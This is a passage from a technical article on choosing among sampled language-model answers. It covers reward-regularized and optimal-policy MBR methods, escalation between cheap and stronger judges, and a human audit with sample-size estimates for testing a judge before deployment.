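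*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, by Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, adds the MBR average to the reward $R$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; R(x, y_i) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives best-of-N, and a very large $\beta$ gives MBR decoding. In the egg example, the elegant wrong answer D scored 5 and the correct answer B scored 4. If D's average similarity to the samples were 0.6 and B's were 0.8, B would win once $\beta$ exceeded 5.

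Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per prompt from two small models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B. They selected among the answers with three weak reward models, whose rank correlations with Eurus, the stronger reward model that graded the results, were 0.32 to 0.40. The combined method beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. A penalty based on the probability of each answer mostly didn't help. Such a penalty treats two answers that differ only in "I will" and "I'll" as unrelated, while a similarity measure treats them as nearly identical.

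This comparison is somewhat biased towards the combined method. Jinnai and colleagues chose $\beta$ using Eurus's scores on separate prompts, and Eurus also graded the final test, so the combined method, unlike best-of-N, was tuned to its grader. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and dataset, so a developer can't copy a published value, but about ten labelled prompts were enough to find a good one. No people rated the answers, and Jinnai and colleagues say human evaluation would be desirable.

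Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues combine the same two signals differently. They start from the distribution that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the generating model $p$:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Their method, optimal-policy MBR, then runs MBR as if the references came from $p^*$. In practice it reuses the ordinary samples and gives each reference a weight that depends on its reward:

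$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \sum_j w_j\, u(y_i, y_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{R(x,y_j)/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{R(x,y_k)/\beta}}$$

A low-scoring sample therefore has little influence on the consensus, whereas in Jinnai and colleagues' formula every sample counts equally as a reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, three samples that share a final answer and score 0.8 together outweigh a lone sample that scores 0.9, because each has 37% of its weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, the lone sample far outweighs the other three.

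The tests used up to 256 samples from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 competition maths problems and 164 programming tasks. Results were checked against answer keys and unit tests, which is stronger evidence than a reward model's scores. Best-of-N was the better baseline for some models, and a reward-weighted majority vote was better for others. Optimal-policy MBR matched or beat the better of the two in most maths settings and came close to it on code. Its main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance whether to trust the reward model or the consensus.

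The system can also use the weights to decide when to stop sampling. If $R$ can't exceed 1, the sum of $e^{(R-1)/\beta}$ over the samples estimates how many of them could have come from $p^*$, and the system keeps sampling until this estimate reaches a target. With Qwen's 7B maths model and matching reward model, one sample was enough for all but the hardest 15% of problems. On code, with a reward model trained for maths, scores were so low that the rule required far too many samples.

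The scorers in these experiments were reward models that rate each step of a solution, not LLM judges, and the tasks had correct answers. Whether the method improves open-ended writing is unknown. Like MBR, both combinations also tend to reject good but unusual answers.

### Outside checks and fallback rules

Where a program can check an answer, it should do so before the judge sees it. A coding system can run the tests, discard the candidates that fail, and let the judge choose among the rest. A judge that favours tidy comments then cannot select a program that fails the tests. For questions with one final answer, a majority vote is a check that takes little computation, and a trusted reference in the judge's prompt helps for the reasons given earlier. These checks cover only what they test, so a program that passes can still be unreadable. Selection can also exploit the gaps in a weak test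 suite.

Most open-ended prompts have no such check, but a system can return the greedy answer when the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge is confident on half of all prompts, and its pick beats the greedy answer 60% of the time on those prompts and 45% of the time on the rest. Always using the pick gives a win rate of 52.5%, while using it only when the judge is confident gives 55%, counting each unchanged answer as half a win.

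Sending only some prompts to a better judge depends on knowing when the first judge's scores are uncertain. The gap between its top two scores is a poor signal of this. In Landesberg's data, the gap had a correlation of only 0.01 with the benefit of using a better judge. Some large gaps came from easy prompts, but others came from hard prompts on which the judge had relied on something superficial, and mistakes of the second kind were more serious. Two other signals had correlations of 0.26: the spread of repeated scores and the width of the interval the judge gave around its score. When Landesberg sent a quarter of the prompts to the better judge, choosing them by interval width captured 26% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, compared with 5% for the score gap. The intervals were too narrow, with only 74% of the "95%" intervals containing the reference score, but their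 relative widths were still informative.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee that pairwise verdicts will agree with people's. A cheap judge decides a pair only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger judge, which may decline to decide. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this cascade guaranteed agreement above 80% while still judging almost 80% of the pairs.

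A developer could apply the same idea to a single comparison between the selected candidate and the greedy answer, though neither Landesberg nor Jung and colleagues tested this. The threshold should come from human verdicts on selected answers, because one set on ordinary pairs may be too lenient for candidates chosen for their high judge scores.

### An audit before deployment

No published correlation can tell a developer whether a particular judge will improve a particular system. A direct test has four parts:

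1. **Sample real candidates.** Use the actual generating model, users' prompts, and the temperature and number of candidates planned for deployment.
2. **Check the ranking.** Have people score every candidate for some of the prompts, then compute the within-prompt correlation, the share of ties for first place and the recovery. In Landesberg's best-of-four data, 50% recovery took a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. About 500 labelled prompts gave an estimate of recovery accurate to within 6 percentage points.
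3. **Run two blind comparisons.** People compare the judge's pick with the greedy answer, and separately with a randomly chosen candidate, without knowing which is which and in random order. The first comparison shows whether users gain anything. The second isolates the judge's contribution, since sampling alone can make answers better or worse than greedy decoding.
4. **Measure the metric bias.** Have the selecting judge and any grading judge give verdicts on the same pairs, and compare their win rates with the human one.

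The human comparisons need more votes than most studies collect. Suppose people truly prefer the judge's pick in a share $p$ of the pairs that aren't ties. To detect this with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of non-tied pairs must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.55$ this gives 783 pairs, and ties add to that total. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of MBR with greedy decoding, 53% of the votes were draws. At that rate, the audit would need about 1,680 pairs.

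| True win rate among non-tied pairs | Non-tied pairs needed | Total pairs with 53% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,680 |
| 60% | 194 | 420 |
| 65% | 85 | 180 |

Each pair should come from a different prompt, because several votes on one prompt aren't independent evidence. A second vote on a few hundred pairs is still worth collecting, to show how often people agree. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowdworkers about $300 per thousand votes. At that rate, 1,680 pairs would cost roughly $500, and both comparisons about $1,000. Expert raters would cost far more, but medical or legal answers need them, since a crowdworker may prefer a convincing error.

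A 55% win rate with that many ties means people prefer the judge's pick on about 26% of prompts and the greedy answer on 21%. A developer should decide before the audit whether a lead of 5 percentage points would justify generating and judging thirty answers to every prompt. If only a larger lead would justify it, a few hundred comparisons are enough for the audit.
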